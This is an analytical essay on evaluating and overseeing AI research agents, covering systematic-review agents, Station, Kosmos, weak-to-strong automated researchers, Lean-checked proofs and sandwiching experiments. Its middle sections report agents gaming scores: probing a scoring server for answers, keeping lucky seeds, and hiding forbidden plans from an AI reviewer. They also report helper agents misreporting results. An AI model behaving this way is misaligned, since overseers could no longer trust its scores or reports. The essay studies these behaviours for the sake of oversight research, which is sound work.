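The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote a script that reproduced every result in the paper. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was the bug in OpenClaw. Of the 11 collaborators of Kirgis and colleagues who made predictions, 9 had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders also liked the agents' literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own initial ones.

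Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results to make a paper look better. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent noticed and kept it out of the final draft.

The research judgement was much worse. The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. In his own experience these particular signals don't work either, so the individual results were probably right and only the general conclusion was unjustified, an error that rerunning the experiments would not have revealed.

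The agent working on personality traits chose five traits by hand. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. David Africa, who graded this paper, objected that the measure could be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not anything like a personality trait has changed.

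Kirgis and colleagues group the problems into five failure modes:

| Failure mode | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes research publishable | They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment |
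| Little backtracking from dead ends | One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5; the other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one |
| Poor awareness of resources | They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents ignored the rules on how long to explore |

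Several of these failures make one another worse. The agents started with their most ambitious idea, gave it a small test, and dropped it when the test found nothing. If an idea is correct but its test would detect the effect only 40% of the time, the agent will discard the idea 60% of the time, and the mistake is permanent if the agent never backtracks. A screener who wrongly discards a relevant study does similar damage. The agents had the time and money to run larger tests, so a bigger budget alone probably wouldn't have solved this.

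### What the AI reviewers noticed

Each agent could at any time send its draft for criticism to a helper agent that saw only the finished PDF and the NeurIPS review form, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. In fifteen rounds of revision, the helper never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the graders' objections. It noticed that the agent had picked the personality traits by hand, and asked how a fixed list of words could tell verbosity from a change of topic. Its objection about the detector was that failure with six hand-designed statistics didn't rule out other approaches.

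The agents made poor use of this feedback for a few reasons. The AI reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They usually answered a fundamental criticism by adding a qualification, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. When the reviewing tools disagreed, the agents relied too much on the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The helper was also too generous, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the graders thought were far from acceptable. This may have suggested to the agents that a few more corrections would be enough.

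Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish how accurate the AI reviewer was, since both papers it reviewed were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record. Nobody checked whether it would accept good papers, and giving it the two human-written papers on the same questions would be an easy first test. Kirgis and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI can already recognise good research, even if it can't yet produce it, and point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better AI researchers.

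The evaluation has other limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Africa's review shows some sign of this. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, he complained that the AI's paper missed the point of his own. But both scores are far below the threshold for acceptance, and the main objections, such as hand-picked data, don't depend on a preference for one approach. The agents also had to produce a paper even if their research failed, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion about the detector.

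Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. This could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. The team published the reviews and much of the other material so that readers can check their interpretation.

To find out whether the failures came from one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted over time, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic deliberately limits its AI research abilities. A stronger model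 might well do better, since Opus 4.8 produced much worse papers in pilot runs without extended reasoning.

### Rediscovering withheld findings

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reports more encouraging results from Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, built on models from three companies, work side by side for 300 turns. People supply the main research question and materials such as a trained AI model to study. The agents choose their own directions, hypotheses and experiments, discuss them, and publish papers in an internal archive after review by another AI. They have no score to maximise, no internet access and no human help during the run.

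Du and Chung added two mechanisms to stop agents from abandoning hard questions for easy ones. One agent, the Supervisor, holds each of the others to an approved research proposal for at least 60 turns and rejects almost every request to change direction. Each agent must also stop every 50 turns to assess its work as an outside expert would. These mechanisms address the same premature choices that Kirgis and colleagues saw, though the Supervisor could also keep an agent on an idea that should be dropped.

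For three of the questions, Du and Chung used papers that ICLR had selected for talks. Before running Station, they divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts. At the end of a run, one agent combined the community's work into a report of about 8,000 words. GPT-5.5 counted a finding as recovered only if the report stated substantially the same claim and gave evidence for it. An author of one of the papers repeated 66 of these judgements without knowing its verdicts or which system had written each report, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64.

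Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Du and Chung gave two other systems at least as much experiment time on the same questions. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a lead agent delegates to helpers, recovered 15.4%, and a version of The AI Scientist recovered 14.4–20.6% depending on the model. The averages hide large differences between kinds of finding:

| Question | Station | Best other system | Findings recovered most often | Findings recovered least often |
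|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI that solves box-pushing puzzles plan ahead? | 75.8% | 19.2% | Its plans are detectable inside the network (99.1%) | Altering the plans changes what it does (60.5%) |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 37.0% | The structure exists (100%) | The structure can predict other outputs (18.5%) |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 11.1% | Simple networks forget gradually (60.5%) | Complex networks forget abruptly, and why (7.4%) |

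In the first two cases, the agents nearly always found the basic pattern but were much less likely to show what follows from it. Running longer helped little, since Station had already recovered 61.2% of the findings after 100 turns. The two mechanisms helped more. When Du and Chung removed both, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. This suggests that the way the agents were organised caused part of the failure in the shadow evaluations, though the comparison covers one question and three runs of each version.

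These numbers are compatible with the 2/6 and 1/6 from the shadow evaluations because they measure something different. They give the share of findings a report recovers, which is a kind of sensitivity, and false claims lower the score only if they contradict a finding on the list. A report with eight correct findings and twenty wrong ones could score as well as one with the same eight and no errors. A conference could well reject a report that recovers most of the findings.

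Some of the models may also have seen the answers in training, since their training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026 and the planning paper came out in April 2025. Du and Chung reply that the other systems used some of the same models and recovered far less, and that remembering a finding earns no credit without experimental evidence. Both are good points, but an agent could still use a half-remembered finding to choose which experiment to run. Chung is also a co-author of the planning paper, on which Station did best.

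Agents get no credit under the list of findings for good ideas that the original authors didn't have, so Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 research proposals that went beyond its findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. So the agents still chose weak directions, even with a supervisor and regular reflection.

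Du and Chung also gave Station two questions without a withheld paper, ran each once, and searched the reports by hand for promising findings. The first concerned subliminal learning, in which one AI model passes a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another through training data unrelated to cats. The agents found that the preference passed on best when training could change a medium-sized part of the second model. Human researchers independently published the same pattern, but both results depended on the training settings. Du and Chung cite a later analysis in which the pattern disappeared once the researcher adjusted the speed of training for each size and used enough data.

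A second finding held up better. The agents discovered that training only the model's early layers could restore the cat preference. Du and Chung also tested this on four other animals, and it raised the preference every time. For cats, the preference rose from about 4% to 30%.

On the other question, about AI models that misdescribe images, the agents proposed weakening part of the model's last two layers. The number of correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tried the same change on 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 points, and three other models improved by between 1.2 and 12.7. The effect was real, but the first test badly exaggerated its size. The new examples were easier for the first model, which left less room to improve, but a sample of 40 could only give a rough estimate anyway.

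### Checking a report statement by statement

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of an AI scientist's claims were wrong. Their company, Edison Scientific, built the system, which is also called Kosmos. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and running about 42,000 lines of code. It then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis.

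Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce a result with their own analysis or find support in the literature themselves. This resembles duplicate review, because the second judgement doesn't rely on the first. The paper gives the percentages, and the counts follow from them and the total:

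| Kind of statement | Statements | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation that combines the two) | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The synthesis figure is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Synthesis was still probably less accurate than data analysis, whose range is about 74% to 92%.

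One of Kosmos's successes shows that a sound analysis can still be misinterpreted. Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice, from a then-unpublished study. It reached the same main conclusion as the human team, that the cooled brains recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy, and its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals were almost identical to theirs. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. But the data showed only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, and settling that question requires measurements over time.

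Reports contain 34 statements on average, so at this error rate about seven in each are wrong, and a reader can't tell which ones without checking. Mitchener and colleagues assume an expert needs two hours for one data analysis when they estimate how much work Kosmos saves. At that rate, independently checking the data statements would take about 37 hours per report. Rerunning the code that Kosmos cites would be much quicker, but it would repeat any mistake in the code.

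The developers chose the three reports, which they describe as representative, so outsiders can't be sure that other reports are equally accurate. The experts also had only two options and couldn't mark a statement as true but trivial. A statement's importance matters because people usually read a report for its synthesis statements, which were the least reliable.

### What outsiders can check

Citations to code are useful only if outsiders can get the code and the records of how the system used it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems to see what their developers had made public:

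| Evidence | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts, the instructions given to the model | 17 | 71% |
| How the developers or the system selected the results to report | 16 | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Any method of checking that the results are novel | 9 | 38% |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that a second run makes the same ones. An execution trace is a log of what the system did. Without either, someone with the code can rerun the system but will probably get a different project, and can't tell whether the published result was typical. Only the trace could show a reader that an agent dropped an idea after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues found most of the failures in their study by reading the logs.

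The figures for code and for seeds or traces are more reliable than the one for novelty. One person coded all the systems, and a second person coded ten of them again without seeing the first coder's answers. They agreed 90% of the time on what the developers had released, but only 60% on the novelty check and on the selection of results, and 50% on how autonomous the system was. The second coder read only the abstracts, while the first had read the full papers, so some of the disagreement probably comes from details missing from the abstracts, and the comparison can't show whether the first coder was right. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the more interpretive rates as rough. They didn't test whether the released code runs, so outsiders may be able to use fewer than 83% of the systems.

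A reproducible result can still be wrong, so Ding and colleagues also asked what decides a system's next step when it feeds its results back into its research. Nine systems do this. In seven, the signal comes from inside the process, such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. The developers of an eighth claim it uses feedback but haven't released evidence of how that works. The ninth is CAMEO, a materials research system from 2020 that predates agents built on language models. It chooses each new experiment based on a physical measurement.

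## Can open research be given the structure of a review?

People can try to make open-ended research easier to check by giving it some of the structure that a review has from the start. They can divide the research into steps small enough to supervise, decide in advance what score counts as success, or ask for a proof that a computer can verify.

### Supervising each step

Ought, the non-profit lab that created the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in 2022 that people should supervise an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together to raise one final score, and no part needs a meaning of its own. A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and developers judge each by how well it does its job.

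Ought gave two main reasons for supervising an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. For many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over decades, nobody can get outcome data in time to use it. Where outcomes are available, a capable enough system may find ways to raise its score without doing what people want. People already trust some things because of the process behind them. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

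The lab started with literature reviews. Its rough procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements is to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study is relevant, randomised and at low risk of bias, and summarise those that are. If none are, the reader relaxes the question and searches again. This is a small systematic review, except that a protocol would restrict the last step.

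Some of these steps are still too large to check at a glance, so the lab proposed splitting them further. In one of its examples, the question "Was this a double-blind study?" splits into whether the participants were unaware of who got which treatment, whether the researchers were unaware of it, and whether there was a placebo. The placebo question splits again into which paragraphs relate to placebos and whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A small model answers this last question and points to the words it relied on, so a person can check the answer by reading one paragraph.

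Splitting the question into sub-questions works here because the paper usually contains the answers, and the definition of "double-blind" determines which sub-questions matter and how to combine them. A bad split can still cause errors. For example, a trial that compares two identical-looking drugs can be double-blind without a placebo, so a system that required a placebo would misclassify it even if it read every paragraph correctly. But a supervisor who knows the definition could spot the mistake and fix it for every later study.

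Now try the same split on "Which hypothesis should we pursue next?":

| Sub-question | Where the answer comes from | Can a person check it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this paper already test the hypothesis? | The paper | Yes |
| Do we have the data and equipment to test it? | A list of what the team has | Yes |
| Has anyone published a result that contradicts it? | A search of the literature | Partly, as with a review's search |
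| How likely is it to be true? | Judgement | No |
| How much would we learn if it were true? | A forecast of later research | No |
| Is there a better hypothesis that nobody has proposed? | No document | No |

Splitting the lower rows further doesn't help much. "How likely is it to be true?" could become "How often have similar hypotheses held up?", but deciding which hypotheses count as similar is about as hard as answering the original question.

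Combining the answers is also harder. Suppose hypothesis A has a 50% chance of being true and would be worth 2 units if true, while hypothesis B has a 5% chance and would be worth 30. The expected values are 1.0 and 1.5, so the team should choose B. If B's chance is really 3%, its expected value is 0.9 and the team should choose A. A supervisor can't tell 3% from 5% by reading an argument. To distinguish them using past results, the supervisor would need the outcomes of roughly 400 comparable hypotheses, and open research lacks such reference answers. This calculation also leaves out the problem of combining evidence whose errors may be related.

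A supervisor can also approve every step and still miss a bad decision. Someone checking only that Eulig's agent had completed each of its five required steps would have found nothing wrong in the runs where the agent dropped a good idea too early.

In 2022, about 1,500 people used Elicit each month, and Ought planned to extend it from literature reviews to evaluating project directions and decomposing research questions. Ought conceded that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones. A commenter on its argument predicted that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to switch to end-to-end training.

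Dividing the work into steps has suited reviews well, as the tests of otto-SR suggest, but the evidence is mixed for open research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that they built at Anthropic in 2026 to do research on AI training. During development, they tried a fixed workflow in which the agents proposed ideas, planned, wrote code, ran a quick test, ran the full training and analysed the results. The agents did better without the workflow. They first ran small experiments to test whether an idea's premise was true, whereas with the workflow they had rushed from a plan to full training.

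This result is weaker evidence against process supervision than it seems. Wen and colleagues draw it from development runs that they didn't validate at full scale. Their workflow prescribed the steps, but nobody seems to have judged each one. They also had a reliable score for success, and the argument for supervising process is strongest where no such score exists. Some structure can also help, as the Supervisor in Du and Chung's Station seems to have done. It mainly stopped agents from giving up on a question too early, while Wen and colleagues' workflow dictated the order of work.

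### Fixing the score

Having dropped the workflow, Wen and colleagues let their agents work however they liked and scored only the results. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak AI model to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for future AI systems that are more capable than people. The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

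PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after the weak model has trained it, and C is its accuracy after training on correct answers. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the weak teacher did as well as correct answers would have.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days (800 hours in total), sharing their findings and code. Their best PGR was 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven, because the agents put in far more hours and could invent new methods, but the gap is very large.

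The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and used that instead of the weak teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to see which ones worked.
- Some agents trained the same method many times with different random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
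- Some recovered correct answers from the scoring server. They changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted, and checked whether the score had risen.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the company detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could still submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 score comes from a test they had practised on.

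Tests on new material give a better idea of how good the methods are. Anthropic reports that the best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about double what the tuned human methods achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for the new tasks, but not the method itself.

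Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. This method had scored 0.78 in the original setting, below the best one, which might have done better here. They suspect that the signal they drew from the larger model was too weak. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

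Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate the PGR. If people had to train an AI system on questions that no person could answer, they would have no C. So a high PGR shows that a method works when an AI acts as the weak supervisor, but someone still has to argue that it would work with human supervisors. Anthropic describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success.

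### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from August 2026, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader set of scores and made them harder to game. The agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. For each kind, Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks and measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each:

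share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40. If it fails to improve even one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The best methods improved all ten behaviours, but by very different amounts:

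| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has indicated is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
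| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

An agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions, so it couldn't recover the answers one at a time. Before training, it had to write a short paper describing the method, which the system froze before any results came in, much as a review team registers its protocol. Two AI monitors read the code, one to check for forbidden shortcuts and the other to check that the code matched the paper. This restores some supervision of the research process, though by AI.

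Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in settings the agents hadn't optimised for. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods helped on almost every failure in Petri, a test in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the conversation. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce methods that generalised, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

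Some of these tests are closer to the training setting than others. For power seeking, the unseen benchmark used different games from a collection the agents had also optimised against. The Petri scenarios were new, but they tested for the ten failures the researchers had already picked.

The evidence that the models kept their other abilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly reduced a model's scores on general knowledge, maths or instruction-following. The tests had so few questions that a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop is within its margin of error, but if the methods had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Some loss is therefore likely. Chen and colleagues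 acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that ability is unchanged.

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

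The researchers, however, got one attempt each and couldn't revise after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure, and when one scored zero, they could see which benchmark had caused it and try again. This difference matters a lot under a geometric mean, where a good idea scores zero overall if it scores zero on one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

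Taking the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison between people and AI. In this division, people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. A fairer test would let the human researchers iterate too, but they cost $150 an hour each, compared with about $4 an hour for an agent.

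In a separate test, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests agents may not need human direction on problems like these. But in both groups, people had already decided which behaviour to fix and how to measure it.

An AI monitor and a second review by Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some attempts did more than one of these). None of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The true rate could be higher, because the final reviewer was the same model as the agents and may fail to recognize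 the same kinds of cheating.

Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. In this experiment the agents optimised the Petri audit score directly, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

The approach depends on people having noticed a failure and built a way to measure it. Bowkis and colleagues were concerned that flawed human judgement would let an automated researcher's errors pass, and Chen and colleagues presented their benchmarks as a response. An objective score removes that judgement from the grading of each method, but the choice of benchmarks still relies on it, and a mistake there would affect all 1,601 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended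 research, and that agents can't work this way on failures that nobody has a benchmark for. Some of these failures may be rare or harmless in today's models but dangerous in later ones.

### Having a computer check the proof

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Some come with proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant.

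If Lean accepts a proof that has no gaps, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Authors can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", so readers look for that word first. Quartz (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI release in August, covering ten long-standing problems, contained no "sorry".

Having a proof checked by computer in a language such as Lean saves people a lot of checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. To find out whether the theorem is true, a person only has to read its statement in Lean and the definitions it uses, and check that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

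The statement needs careful reading, because it may not match what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that for any positive number x, however small, there is a whole number n for which 1/n is less than x. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero. If the author forgets to require that n is greater than zero, the proof can use n = 0, since 0 is less than x. Lean will accept this proof, though it shows nothing about small fractions. An expert would notice this mistake, but the definitions in a research-level theorem can run to many pages.

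A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a $1 million prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the paper with its Lean proof and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore be fairly confident that a solution exists, but no computer has checked the argument in the paper.

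Most of the October results have no such check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some proofs without a Lean check to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

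Expert reading is a slower and less certain check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but that OpenAI had to give up on another it had been confident about. Reading also gets harder as proofs get longer. In October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has withheld the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

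Without a formal proof, it also matters how many problems the model failed to solve. Suppose it solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote wrong but plausible proofs for the other 3,700. If OpenAI's checks caught 98% of the wrong proofs, 74 would get through, and about one in five of the published results would be wrong. If the model had solved 300 of 1,000 problems, only 14 wrong proofs would get through, and about one in 22 of the published results would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI should publish the thousands of problems its model didn't solve, as Sutherland has requested. The number of failures wouldn't matter if the published proofs were checked in Lean.

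Outside mathematics, formal proof covers much less of the work. A physicist could use Lean to check that a prediction follows from a theory, but not that the theory describes the world or that a detector was working. Similarly, a proof that an AI system is safe would be only as good as its assumptions about how the system behaves.

Even in mathematics, a Lean check doesn't show whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list inspired by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. The website that lists the problems had marked them as open only because the person who runs it didn't know of the solutions. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, and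 checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mistake.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result matters, or whether anyone can learn from it. Some of the October results clearly interest mathematicians. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about the distribution of prime numbers, would immediately win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Other manuscripts are of little use in their present form. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems in the collection and couldn't understand it. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown the paper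 away.

People also chose which results to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the 722 manuscripts are the ones OpenAI judged significant enough. The mathematicians who advised the company on the release haven't endorsed the results, and OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions, which are very specific or go against what experts believed. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has done some of the most open-ended part of the research, and Lean can verify its answers but not its choice of questions.

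## When does success on checkable tasks justify trust on other tasks?

People most need oversight on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, but researchers can't measure how well an oversight method works on those tasks. This already affects which tasks researchers study. Anthropic tested its automated researchers on alignment failures such as deception partly because many of them had public benchmarks, unlike harder-to-supervise work such as developing scalable oversight. Most evidence about oversight therefore comes from checkable tasks, and anyone who relies on it for other tasks needs a reason to think it applies there.

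### Non-experts, a model and experts

Researchers can study the problem by recreating it with tasks whose answers they know but the people overseeing the AI don't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a design called sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers choose a task that an AI model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge only the final result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice.

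The non-experts are in the position that everyone may be in with more capable AI. They have a knowledgeable but untrustworthy assistant and no sure way to tell which of its answers are right. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, before any expert gives feedback, so that people could use it where no experts exist.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant, far weaker than current systems. Participants used it to answer multiple-choice questions from two datasets, and the datasets' correct answers took the place of the experts. The MMLU questions came from exams in specialised subjects. The QuALITY questions were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

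| | MMLU (exam questions) | QuALITY (long stories, five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result from the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the model or people alone, but they also became overconfident. When Bowman and colleagues combined the MMLU participants' answers, the combined answers had 99% confidence on 84 of 100 questions, but only 81% of those 84 were correct. An overseer who accepted those 84 answers would expect about one error, but 16 of them were wrong.

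The evidence comes from eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant per task who did better alone than the model did. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question. This removed one of the hardest parts of real oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use.

Later researchers have moved the design closer to practical work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where a non-expert describes a program in ordinary language but can't review the code the AI writes. It compares what the AI builds under non-expert supervision with what it builds under expert supervision.

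### Where systematic reviews fit

A systematic review fits this design well. The model is an AI reviewer, the non-expert might be a policy adviser with one afternoon to decide whether to rely on the AI's review, and the experts are a team that has judged every record in duplicate and settled its disagreements. Researchers can then compare the errors the adviser finds with those the team finds. This is a more realistic test than multiple-choice questions because the adviser has to decide which parts of a long document to check.

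The design fits less well as the AI improves. Otto-SR screened records more accurately than the graduate-trained reviewers it was compared with, so when it disagrees with one of them, the reviewer may well be wrong. The design then has to replace the experts with a slower procedure, such as duplicate review followed by adjudication of every discrepancy.

Reviews also test only some of what makes oversight hard. The adviser mainly lacks time, and could do the review with training and a year or two. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants were short of time on the story questions and short of knowledge on the exam questions. Help from the model raised their accuracy by 28 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the exams. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the participants' notes suggest a reason for the gap. On the stories, they could ask the model for a quotation and then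 look for it in the text. On the exams, they sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they had no way to check. They also found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message.

A reader of an AI-written review can use the included studies the way the participants used the stories. So reviews are a good testbed for AI that produces more than people can read, but a weaker one for AI that understands things its overseers don't.

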